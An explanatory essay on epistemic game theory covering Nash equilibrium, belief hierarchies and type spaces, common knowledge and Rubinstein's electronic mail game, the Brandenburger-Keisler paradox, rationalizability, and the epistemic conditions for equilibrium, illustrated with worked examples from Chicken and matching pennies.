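# How other strategic agents limit what an agent can believe, predict and choose

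## Choosing in a world that contains other choosers

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on the choices of more than one decision-maker. It is used in economics, biology, political science, philosophy and computer science. Decision theory deals with a single chooser facing an uncertain world, such as a farmer deciding whether to plant early. Whether a late frost comes doesn't depend on what the farmer expects. The farmer can therefore use weather records to estimate the probability of frost, estimate the harvest in each case and pick the better option.

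The same farmer has another kind of problem when setting a price for the crop against one rival seller. The rival's price depends on what the rival expects the farmer to charge, and the farmer's price depends on a guess about that expectation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) contrasts Robinson Crusoe with a trader in a market. Alone on his island, Crusoe controls every variable that affects his result except for things like the weather, which he can handle with probabilities and averages. The trader tries to maximize a result that depends partly on variables controlled by other people, who are maximizing results of their own. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that the trader cannot describe these people's behaviour by statistical assumptions alone, because they reason just as the trader does.

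Some philosophers reject that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes Robert Stalnaker's view that the acts of other agents are "just facts about an uncertain world", like chance events and natural disasters, and that choosing among other agents requires no special concept of rationality. The two positions are closer than they look, because the farmer can still put a probability on the rival's price. But the rival's past prices may stop being a guide once the rival notices that the farmer relies on them, whereas forty years of frost records remain just as good a guide after the farmer acts on them.

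The difficulty is greatest when there are only a few participants. In a very large market, each trader's influence may become negligible, and the trader can then treat prices much as the farmer treats frost, as something their own choices don't affect. Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped that large numbers would simplify the problem in this way, as they do in physics, where a gas with an enormous number of particles is easier to handle than nine planets. They also warned that nobody had proved this, and that the problem would return if large groups of traders acted together.

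### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Much of the standard vocabulary goes back to the mathematician John Nash. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. The *payoff* measures how much the player values the outcome, all things considered, so a generous player's payoffs already reflect that generosity. A *strategy* is a complete plan that covers every situation the player might face. When all players move once, at the same time, a pure strategy is an action.

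In the simplest case, a player's *belief* is a probability distribution over what the others will do. A *best response* is a strategy that gives the player the highest expected payoff given that belief. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each pure strategy, such as 60 percent to heads and 40 percent to tails. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, each a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

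Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their strategies. His proof defines a procedure that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts some of each player's weight towards the pure strategies that would do better than that player's current mix, given what the others are doing. The new combination varies continuously with the old one, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the procedure leaves at least one combination unchanged. At that combination, no player has a better strategy to shift towards, so it is an equilibrium. The proof does not show that players who kept adjusting in this way would reach an equilibrium.

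By definition, a player in equilibrium gives positive probability only to actions that are equally good against the others' strategies, and no other action is better. Otherwise the player would gain by moving probability from a worse action to a better one. Equilibrium calculations rely mainly on this property.

Nash's players choose independently, and nobody enforces agreements between them. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist John Harsanyi called the distinction between games with and without enforceable agreements one of Nash's fundamental contributions. Without enforcement, an agreement lasts only if each party prefers to keep it when it expects the others to keep it.

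Players often meet more than once. In a *repeated game*, they play the same game round after round and can usually see what happened earlier, so a strategy can make each action depend on earlier ones. Theorists add up payoffs over time using a *discount factor*, a number δ between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. If δ is 0.9, a player who receives 3 in every round forever has a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) = 30. The discount factor can represent impatience, the chance that there will be another round, or both.

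### Three running games

Three small games show most of the problems that other agents create. Each cell in the table gives the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| Game (action A / action B) | Both A | First A, second B | First B, second A | Both B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
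| Chicken (swerve / go straight) | 6, 6 | 2, 7 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, because whichever player lost would rather have shown the other side. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability, and each has an expected payoff of 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player must make the choice truly unpredictable because an opponent who can predict it will win.

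The prisoner's dilemma dates from 1950. Kuhn and colleagues recount that the mathematician Albert Tucker invented it for a seminar he gave to psychologists at Stanford. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would do better if both cooperated. They can each predict the other's action perfectly and still end up with 1.

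Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The payoffs in the table come from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. The game therefore has two equilibria in definite actions. In each, one driver goes straight and gets 7, while the other swerves and gets 2.

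Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium. Suppose the second driver swerves with probability *p*. The first driver's expected payoff is then 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*, from swerving and 7*p* from going straight. The first driver is willing to mix only if these are equal, which happens at *p* = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so the first driver also swerves with probability 2/3, and each driver's expected payoff is 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Both drivers swerve with probability 4/9, exactly one swerves with probability 4/9, and they crash with probability 1/9.

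The first driver's payoffs determine how often the second driver swerves in the mixed equilibrium, so a larger reward can leave the first driver worse off. Suppose the first driver's reward for going straight past a swerving opponent rises from 7 to 8, with everything else unchanged. The first driver is now willing to mix only if 2 + 4*p* = 8*p*, so the second driver must swerve with probability 1/2. If play stays at the mixed equilibrium, the first driver's expected payoff drops from 14/3 to 4 because the second driver swerves less often. This cannot happen in a decision against nature, such as a farmer's choice of when to plant, where a higher price for the early crop cannot make the farmer worse off.

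Theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy describes, though the disagreement doesn't change the calculation for Chicken. On one reading, the player actually chooses at random, by flipping a coin or rolling a die. On another, the player has settled on a definite action, and the probabilities express the opponents' uncertainty about it. Aumann prefers the second reading, and points out that a player in equilibrium has no reason of their own to randomize, since the mixing only keeps the others from deviating.

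So far both drivers have chosen without seeing what the other does. Suppose the first driver can visibly commit to going straight, say by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The second driver would now get 2 for swerving and 0 for crashing, so the second driver swerves and the first gets 7, the largest payoff in the table. This is the *leader payoff*, the most a player can secure by visibly committing first when the other player then makes their best response. In the prisoner's dilemma the leader payoff is only 1, because the other player defects against any action the leader commits to. In matching pennies a player who commits to one side of the coin is certain to lose. The best commitment is to choose each side with equal probability, which secures an average payoff of 0.

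A commitment needs something to enforce it. In a military example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, commanders can rarely make retreat physically impossible, so they shoot deserters, which makes running at least as dangerous for a soldier as standing to fight.

### When a strategy is achievable

Here, an *epistemic strategy* is a rule for forming beliefs that covers what evidence to seek, how to update on it, and what to report to others. A *decision strategy* is a rule for turning beliefs and preferences into actions. For example, "expect the other driver to do what most drivers have done" is an epistemic strategy, and "play a best response to that expectation" is a decision strategy.

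The farmer facing frost can judge forecasting and planting separately. The forecasting method is good if its forecasts are accurate, and the planting rule is good if it makes the best use of them. Among other agents, a forecast can change what it predicts, because it shapes the forecaster's own actions and the others respond to those actions or anticipate them. We can then ask of any strategy for believing or deciding whether it is achievable at all. This can mean three different things: that everyone can hold it consistently at the same time, that agents can reach it by learning, or that it survives once others know of it and respond.

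Consistency fails easily in Chicken. A driver who always expects the opponent to swerve, and so goes straight, does very well among timid drivers. If both drivers adopt this rule, both go straight, their beliefs are false and they each get 0. Nash equilibrium is the usual test for this kind of consistency, but when a game has several equilibria, it doesn't ensure that the players choose the same one. Nash called a game solvable only if players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium together. All two-person games with exactly opposed interests meet this condition, but Chicken does not, because if each driver picks "straight" from the equilibrium that favours that driver, they crash.

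Even when a game has only one equilibrium, that does not explain why anyone should play it, so something else has to bring the players to it. Each player's reason for playing their part is the belief that the other will play theirs. Aumann grants that many people will find this circular, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

Players might reach equilibrium through experience. Kuhn and colleagues report that Nash's doctoral thesis contained two interpretations of equilibrium that he never published elsewhere. One of them, "mass action", concerns many participants who learn from experience which strategies work well. Whether this leads to equilibrium depends on how they use their experience. Suppose two drivers play Chicken repeatedly, each choosing the best response to what the other did in the previous round. If one went straight and the other swerved, they repeat those actions forever,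 and they are in equilibrium. If both swerved, both go straight in the next round and crash, then both swerve again, and they continue this cycle without ever reaching an equilibrium. Their payoffs alternate between 6 and 0 and average 3, well below the 14/3 of the mixed equilibrium.

These drivers could easily notice that their opponent is adjusting too, but they ignore it. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, makes a similar complaint about the nineteenth-century economist Cournot, whose analysis of two competing firms led to prolonged argument because the firms did not use the information they had. Streb thinks the second interpretation in Nash's thesis, the "rational" one, removes this problem, since players who know the structure of the game can work out its solution and use it to predict one another. But this interpretation also requires that players still want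 to act as predicted once they have worked out the prediction.

Strategies differ widely in how well they do once an opponent knows them. In matching pennies, "always show heads" loses every round to an opponent who knows it, while the even mixture earns 0 on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. "Go straight" in Chicken does better when it is known, provided that the other driver learns of it in time and has not made the same commitment. The mixed strategy in Chicken is more fragile than its being part of an equilibrium suggests. An opponent who knows that a driver swerves with probability 2/3 expects 14/3 from either action, and so has no reason to prefer the equilibrium strategy to any other. If the opponent always goes straight, the opponent's expected payoff is unchanged, but the mixing driver's falls from 14/3 to 4/3.

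## How beliefs about other agents' beliefs are modelled

In a game of Chicken between two drivers, Ann and Bob, Ann does best to go straight if the probability that Bob swerves is above 2/3, and to swerve if it is below. To estimate that probability, she needs a belief about what Bob expects her to do. His expectation presumably depends on what he thinks she expects of him, so she needs a belief about that too, and the chain of beliefs has no natural last step.

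Game theorists number beliefs about other agents by order. Ann's *first-order belief* covers only Bob's actions. Her *second-order belief* is a probability distribution over pairs of an action Bob might take and a first-order belief he might hold about her. Her third-order belief adds his possible second-order beliefs, and so on without end. The whole sequence is her *belief hierarchy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a hierarchy coherent when each level agrees with the level below. For example, if Ann's first-order belief gives Bob a 0.8 chance of swerving, the probabilities that her second-order belief assigns to pairs in which he swerves must add up to 0.8.

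### From endless hierarchies to types

Nobody can write out an infinite sequence of distributions for each player. John Harsanyi avoided the need to in a three-part paper of 1967–68 about games in which players may not know one another's payoffs. He gave each player a *type*, a label that stands for the player's private information and all the player's beliefs, including those about the other players' types. The theorist then has to specify only one joint probability distribution for each type, over the other players' actions and types.

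In this invented example of Chicken, Ann and Bob can each be bold or wary, and each row gives one type's beliefs about the other driver.

| Type | Other is wary and swerves | Other is wary and goes straight | Other is bold and swerves | Other is bold and goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold Ann | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wary Ann | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Bold Bob | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wary Bob | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

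Each type's first-order belief that the other driver will swerve is the sum of the probabilities in the two columns where that driver swerves. Bold Ann assigns a probability of 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 to Bob swerving, so her best response is to go straight. Wary Ann assigns it only 0.3, so her best response is to swerve. Bold Bob assigns a probability of 0.9 to Ann swerving and should go straight, while wary Bob assigns it 0.4 and should swerve.

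Bold Ann's second-order belief depends on which type of Bob she expects to meet. She thinks he is wary with probability 0.8, and wary Bob expects her to swerve with probability 0.4. She thinks he is bold with probability 0.2, and bold Bob expects her to swerve with probability 0.9. To find her third-order belief, we use the table again to see what each type of Bob believes about Ann. Wary Bob, for instance, thinks there is a 0.4 chance that he faces wary Ann, who expects him to swerve with probability 0.3, and a 0.6 chance that he faces bold Ann, who expects him to swerve with probability 0.8. The same four rows determine all higher-order beliefs.

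The table has to list actions and types jointly because Ann may want to know whether Bob will act rationally, meaning that his action fits his beliefs. He does if he is wary and swerves, or if he is bold and goes straight. Bold Ann gives these two cases a total probability of 0.8, so she gives a probability of 0.2 to Bob making a mistake. If we knew only that she gives 0.8 to his swerving and 0.8 to his being wary, the probability she gives to his acting rationally could be anything from 0.6 to 1.

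Theorists often add the requirement that the four rows come from a single distribution that Ann and Bob shared before they learned their types. This requirement, called the *common prior*, strongly affects whether agents can knowingly disagree.

A small table like this one also makes strong assumptions. Ann and Bob both take for granted that Bob has only two possible states of mind, and that in neither does he assign a probability of 0.5 to her swerving. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, every finite model excludes some consistent combinations of beliefs. Some theorists defend such restrictions as a description of context, since shared history or convention may lead players to rule out that the others hold certain beliefs. But a theorist who knows of no such context needs a larger model.

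Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a *universal type space* in 1985. It contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, provided that the players also believe one another's hierarchies are coherent, believe that the others believe this, and so on. Each type in the space corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the other players' actions and types, and every such distribution belongs to some type. Every type in Ann and Bob's table has a counterpart there with the same hierarchy. So when beliefs are probabilities, a theorist can use Harsanyi's shortcut without leaving out any of these hierarchies.

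### Common knowledge and its near-misses

Knowledge needs a different model from probability. Aumann's model starts with a set of possible states of the world and, for each player, divides it into cells of states that the player cannot tell apart. A player *knows* a proposition if it is true in every state in the cell that contains the actual state. Because that cell includes the actual state, anything a player knows is true.

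The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the model with a puzzle about friends who have eaten barbecued ribs. Some have sauce on their faces, and each can see everyone's face except their own. In a two-person version, Ann and Bob are both messy. There are four possible states: both are messy, only Ann is, only Bob is, or neither is. Ann sees Bob's messy face, so her cell contains "both" and "only Bob". Bob sees Ann's, so his contains "both" and "only Ann". Each therefore knows that at least one person is messy.

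Something is *mutual knowledge* in a group when everyone in the group knows it. If Ann and Bob both have messy faces and each can see only the other's, they both know that somebody is messy. But Ann doesn't know that Bob knows it. For all she knows, her own face is clean, in which case Bob would see a clean face and couldn't rule out that nobody is messy.

*Common knowledge* requires that everyone knows a proposition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann gave a finite test for this. A proposition is common knowledge if it is true in every state that a chain of steps can reach from the actual state. Each step moves between two states in the same cell of some player, and the player can change from step to step. In the example, a chain runs from "both" through "only Bob" to "neither", so it is not common knowledge that somebody is messy.

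Now the cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face. The announcement removes "neither" from the set of states. Neither diner moves at the first ring. This removes "only Ann" and "only Bob", because a lone messy diner would have seen that the other was clean and wiped their own face. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. With *k* messy diners, all of them do so at the *k*th ring. If *k* is at least 2, everyone already knew that someone was messy, and the announcement changes their behaviour only by making this common knowledge.

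The cook creates common knowledge only if he is telling the truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge*. Otherwise he produces at most *common belief*, in which everyone believes the proposition, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Game theorists usually take "believes" here to mean "gives probability 1". Common belief can be false. If both faces are clean and the diners trust the cook, each sees the other's clean face, concludes that the sauce must be on their own and wipes it needlessly.

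The psychologist Herbert Clark rejected common belief as an account of people's mental states because its infinitely many levels may seem too much for a finite mind. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, finds this objection weak. He believes, for every number n, that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times, and holding these infinitely many beliefs puts no strain on him. Common knowledge can rest on something equally compact, since in Aumann's model it always follows from a *public event*, one that everyone knows about whenever it occurs, such as an announcement to the whole table.

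It is harder to say what difference the higher levels make to behaviour. Lederman discusses a classroom example by Daniel Greco, in which a professor promises each student $10 if they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. If she tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, they will probably all write "Maine". If she whispers it to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, they all know it but have no reason to expect one another to write it. She can raise the level of mutual knowledge by whispering more. For instance, she can tell each student that she has told everyone where she grew up, but that no other student knows she has told everyone. It is hard to judge what rational students would do after four hundred such layers.

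### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gave a precise answer for a similar case. The version below, which Lederman takes from Stephen Morris, has slightly different payoffs and a slightly stronger result. A fair coin decides whether Ann and Bob play the unfavourable or the favourable game, and each then chooses A or B. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

| Game | Both A | Ann A, Bob B | Ann B, Bob A | Both B |
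|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Favourable | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Action A always yields a payoff of 0. In the unfavourable game, action B always yields −2. In the favourable game, B yields 1 if the other player also chooses it and −2 otherwise, so B is worth choosing only if the other player chooses it with probability above 2/3.

Only Ann sees the coin. If the game is favourable, her computer automatically sends Bob a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has the same small probability *e* of getting lost, independently of the others, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

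The argument starts with the lowest message counts. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, the game is unfavourable and she chooses A. If Bob's has sent nothing, either the game is unfavourable, which had probability 1/2, or it is favourable and Ann's first message got lost, which had probability *e*/2. The unfavourable game is therefore more likely, with probability 1/(1 + *e*). Bob would lose 2 by choosing B in the unfavourable game and could gain at most 1 in the favourable one, so he also chooses A.

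Now suppose that Ann's computer has sent one message. She knows that the game is favourable, but she has had no reply. Either her message got lost, with probability *e*, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. Given that one of these happened, the probability that her own message got lost is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*),

which is more than 1/2. This calculation is the main step in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If Ann's message got lost, Bob's count is 0 and he chooses A. So the chance that he chooses B is below 1/2, well short of the 2/3 she needs, and she chooses A.

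Bob is in the same position after sending one message. He thinks it more likely than not that his confirmation never reached Ann. In that case her count is still 1 and, as just shown, she chooses A, so he chooses A too. The same reasoning applies at every higher count. With *e* at 0.01, the computers send about a hundred messages on average before one gets lost. Ann and Bob then each know that the game is favourable, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels, but they still can't coordinate on B. If it were common knowledge that the game was favourable, they could rationally both choose B and get 1 each.

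By Aumann's test, Ann and Bob never have common knowledge that the game is favourable. If we number the states by the total number of messages sent, Bob can't tell state 0 from state 1, Ann can't tell 1 from 2, Bob can't tell 2 from 3, and so on. However long the exchange was, this chain leads back to state 0, where the game is unfavourable.

Lederman reports that many people find this result highly counterintuitive, and he sets out several ways to resist the lesson that coordination needs common knowledge. One of them goes back to Rubinstein, who noted that the players can coordinate if the exchange has to stop at some fixed number of messages, as it always does in everyday life. Suppose Ann's computer sends a single message and Bob's never replies. If Bob chooses B whenever the message arrives, Ann's expected payoff from B in the favourable game is (1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 1 − 3*e*, which is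 positive as long as fewer than a third of messages get lost. When the message arrives, Bob knows that Ann will choose B, so he chooses B too. With *e* at 0.01, they succeed in 99 percent of favourable games, whereas with unlimited confirmations they would never succeed.

The contrast is explained by common *p*-belief, a notion Dov Monderer and Dov Samet developed in 1989. A person *p-believes* a proposition if they give it a probability of at least *p*. A proposition is *common p-belief* if some event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, everyone p-believes both that it has occurred and that the proposition is true. When Ann's single message arrives, Bob is certain that it has, and Ann gives its arrival probability 1 − *e*. The proposition that the game is favourable is therefore common p-belief, with *p* = 1 − *e*.

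The endless exchange adds levels of knowledge, but it can't produce similarly high shared confidence. When the computers have sent exactly ten messages, Ann thinks it more likely that they have sent only nine, so she gives a probability below 1/2 to the event that they have sent at least ten. The same problem arises at any other number. The favourable game is therefore common p-belief only for values of *p* below 1/2, and B requires a value above 2/3.

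The induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Lederman also describes how Monderer and Samet's idea relaxes this requirement. If the players have only common *p*-belief in the set-up and in each other's rationality, then for suitable values of *p* they can coordinate on B after finitely many messages.

Real people may well stop reasoning long before the induction is complete. If Ann expects Bob to choose B whenever his count is above ten, then B is her best response when her count is twenty. Lederman cites experiments in which people did little better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes, of the form "he thinks that she believes that he wants…". This makes it doubtful that people track dozens of levels, though it is only indirect evidence of how they would play this game. *Faulty Communication*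 shows, however, that the failure to coordinate also occurs outside Rubinstein's exact set-up, with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

### The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed in 2006 that no model, however large, can represent every belief that one player could hold about another, though the universal type space may suggest otherwise. They call a player's strongest belief, the one that implies everything else the player believes, the player's *assumption*. Their paradox starts from this sentence, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

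The sentence is easiest to read from the inside out. Let C be the claim that Ann believes Bob's assumption is wrong. The whole sentence then means "Ann believes that Bob assumes C". The problem arises when we try to work out whether C is true.

Suppose that C is true, so Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She is aware of her own beliefs, so she also believes C. But she believes that Bob assumes C, so she believes his assumption is right. If her beliefs are consistent, she can't also believe that it is wrong, so C is false.

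Suppose instead that C is false, so Ann does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong. She is aware of this too, so she believes that C is false. Since she thinks that Bob assumes C, she believes that his assumption is wrong, which makes C true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann cannot be consistent and self-aware and have the belief that the sentence attributes to her, even though each part of the sentence makes sense.

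The general theorem concerns models in which each type considers some of the other player's types possible and rules out the rest. Such a model is *complete* for a language if, for every set of one player's types that the language can define, some type of the other player considers exactly the types in that set possible. No model can be complete for all sets. A set always has more subsets than members, so Ann would need more types than Bob and Bob would need more types than Ann.

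Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model is complete even for the sets definable in its own first-order language. This language can refer to the types and their beliefs, and is built from words such as "not", "and", "every" and "some". Comparing the number of types with the number of definable sets can't prove this result, because an infinite model can have as many types as definable sets.

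The proof follows the paradox. Let D be the set of Ann's types that believe Bob's assumption is wrong. D is definable in the language, so in a complete model some of Bob's types assume D. The set of Bob's types that assume D is also definable, so some type of Ann assumes that Bob belongs to it. This type is certain that Bob assumes D, so she believes his assumption is wrong if and only if she is outside D. But D consists of the types that believe his assumption is wrong, so she is in D if and only if she is outside it, which is a contradiction.

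This is consistent with Mertens and Zamir's result, because their space is complete in another sense. It has a type for every coherent hierarchy of probabilities, but some sets that can be defined in logic may not be the strongest belief of any type. A type's strongest belief is usually taken to be the smallest closed set to which it gives probability 1, where a closed set includes its own boundary. The set of Bob's types that give Ann's swerving a probability below 0.5 leaves out its boundary, so it is not the strongest belief of any type of Ann. Completeness is possible again if it is required only for certain kinds of set. In 2005, Mariotti, Meier and Piccione constructed a model that is complete for the compact sets of a well-behaved space, which are closed sets of a particularly manageable kind. Aumann's models of knowledge have no general counterpart to the universal type space, though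 some qualified versions exist.

### The theorist's view and the player's view

A reader of the table for Chicken sees all four rows, but bold Ann has only her own beliefs, and it isn't obvious how she could learn the rest of the model. Liu argues in *On Some Surprises and Limitations of Epistemic Models* that theorists prove results about such models from an outside position that the players may be unable to share.

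Liu's main example is an agent who knows only truths and always knows that she knows them, but may not realize when she doesn't know something. Suppose that Ann would know if an alarm were ringing, but when it is silent, she doesn't notice the silence and considers both possibilities open. If she learns that her knowledge works this way, she can infer that the alarm is silent, because she is unsure and would be sure if it were ringing. She now knows this without any new evidence about the alarm, and the model no longer describes her. Liu concludes that an agent of this kind can't know how her own knowledge is organized.

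Aumann's players avoid the puzzle because they always know what they don't know. But Aumann also wanted to combine the player's view with the theorist's, so he used states of the world that specify everything, including what every player does, knows and thinks about the others' thoughts. Liu doubts that finite beings could grasp such states. Another difficulty arises when players can be mistaken, because they may have *blindspots*, states that they never consider possible whatever happens. If it never occurs to Bob that Ann might throw her steering wheel out of the window, a theorist can include that state in the model and mark it as one Bob overlooks, but Bob can't do this himself.

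A defender of type spaces can reply that the table is only the theorist's record, and that it describes Ann's beliefs correctly even if she has never seen it. This is a good answer when the model only describes what players believe. It is less convincing for the electronic mail game, where Ann and Bob have to work through the induction themselves. To do that, each needs to know how the messages travel and how often they get lost, and to be certain that the other knows this too.

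## What assuming that everyone is rational does and does not settle

The argument against choosing B in the electronic mail game relies on *common belief in rationality*. Rationality here requires only that a player's action fits their beliefs, however odd those beliefs are. Common belief in rationality is enough to predict what everyone will do in some games, but it rules out no actions in others, including matching pennies and Chicken.

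### Rationalizable strategies

A strategy is *rationalizable* if a player could choose it under common belief in rationality. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, arrived at the idea independently. For two players, *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* starts from *justifiable* strategies, which are best responses to some belief about the other player's choice. That belief may be silly, for example that the other player will do something they could never have a reason to do. Rationalizability excludes such beliefs by requiring a best response to a belief that gives positive probability only to strategies the other player could justify with a belief that meets the same condition, and so on.

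Theorists can find these strategies by elimination. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher expected payoff whatever the other players do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that no belief makes a strategy a best response exactly when another strategy, possibly a mixed one, strictly dominates it. A rational player never uses a strictly dominated strategy, so the theorist removes it from the game. Other strategies may then be strictly dominated in the smaller game, so the theorist repeats the process until none are. Under common belief in rationality, players choose only strategies that survive. For every surviving strategy, there are also beliefs that would lead such a player to choose it, so this assumption alone can't rule out any more strategies.

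One round of elimination leaves only defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but a guessing game needs many more. Each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the target is two thirds of the average. Each player pays a fine in proportion to their distance from the target. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and any guess above 66.7 brings a larger fine than 66.7 would. A rational player therefore guesses at most 66.7. A player who also believes that the others are rational expects an average of at most 66.7, so they guess at most 44.4. If they also believe that the others believe everyone is rational, the limit falls to 29.6. After *n* steps the limit is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, which drops below 1 at the twelfth step, and only 0 survives every step.

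The usual version of the game pays a fixed prize to whoever comes closest, and there the elimination is much slower. A guess above 66.7 never does better than 66.7, but it only sometimes does worse. If everyone else guesses 100, 99 wins just as surely as 66.7 does. *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games* (Seel and Tsakas, 2017) shows that when players must choose whole numbers, strict elimination removes only the highest remaining number in each round, so getting from 100 down to 1 takes ninety-nine rounds. With four or more players, elimination then stops, leaving both 0 and 1, because if everyone else guesses 1, the target is about two thirds, which is nearer to 1 than to 0.

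With three or more players, it also matters whether a player may think that the others' choices are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Brandenburger and Friedenberg, retold here with coins. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and a third player, Carol, picks one of three bets. She wins 3 on the first if Ann shows heads, 3 on the second if Ann shows tails, and 2 on the third if the two coins match. If Carol is certain that the coins will match but thinks heads and tails are equally likely, she expects to win 2 on the third bet and 1.5 on each of the others. If she thinks that Ann and Bob choose independently, the third bet is never her best one. Bernheim and Pearce required players to believe that the others choose independently, whereas elimination by strict dominance also allows them to believe that the others' choices are correlated. With only two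 players, the definitions agree.

### Rational players who miss equilibrium

In matching pennies, Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Neither action strictly dominates the other for either player, so eliminating dominated actions removes neither. Ann can justify heads by expecting heads from Bob, who would show heads if he expected tails from her. She would show tails if she expected tails from Bob, who would show tails if he expected heads from her. This returns to Ann's original choice, so each action is justified by a belief that the other player is rational, and all four pairs of actions are compatible with common belief in rationality.

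In Chicken, Ann can go straight because she expects Bob to swerve, and she can explain his swerving by supposing that he expects her to go straight. Bob can reason the same way about Ann. Both then go straight and get 0, though each is rational and neither doubts the other's rationality. Their only error is about what the other will do, and common belief in rationality doesn't prevent it. According to Bernheim, a player who must choose without seeing the others' choices is rational if consistent beliefs support the choice, even if it turns out badly.

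Players sometimes prefer other outcomes to equilibrium. Bernheim gives an example of a game whose only equilibrium gives each player 3. Each player also has two other rationalizable strategies. If both players use only these and outguess each other equally often, they each get 3.5 on average, so both would rule out the equilibrium strategies if they could.

Bernheim concluded that Nash equilibrium adds a psychological hypothesis to rationality, and that this hypothesis is plausible only in some games. He suspected that real people may more often try to outwit one another than all recognize the equilibrium as the obvious thing to play. He also rejected the argument that repetition would lead them to the equilibrium, because players who know they will meet again are playing a different and larger game.

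### What players must know to be in equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players must know for equilibrium to follow. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Their actions then form an equilibrium, since each action is a best response to the others. But matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite actions, so two rational players can't both know which side of the coin the other will show.

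For games like this, Aumann and Brandenburger interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. They call a player's first-order belief a *conjecture*, and by "know" they mean "assign probability 1 to". They prove that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that they are both rational, and know each other's conjectures.

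Chicken shows how the proof works. Suppose that Ann gives Bob a 0.8 chance of swerving, and that he knows this. He also knows her payoffs and that she is rational, so he must be certain that she will go straight, because 0.8 is above 2/3. His only best response is to swerve. Ann knows his conjecture, his payoffs and that he is rational, so she should be certain that he will swerve, which contradicts the 0.8 we began with. Only the conjectures in the game's three equilibria avoid this contradiction. In the mixed equilibrium the drivers may still crash, because the theorem guarantees that their conjectures are in equilibrium, but not that their actions are.

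All three premises are necessary. If Bob didn't know Ann's payoffs, he couldn't infer her action from her conjecture. If she were rational but he didn't know it, he might expect her to make a mistake. Without knowledge of conjectures, the drivers' choices need only be rationalizable, so they can crash while certain that they won't. But one level of knowledge is enough. Bob must know Ann's conjecture, but he needn't know that she knows his. Many theorists had supposed that equilibrium depends on common knowledge, and Aumann and Brandenburger admit that they had written similar things.

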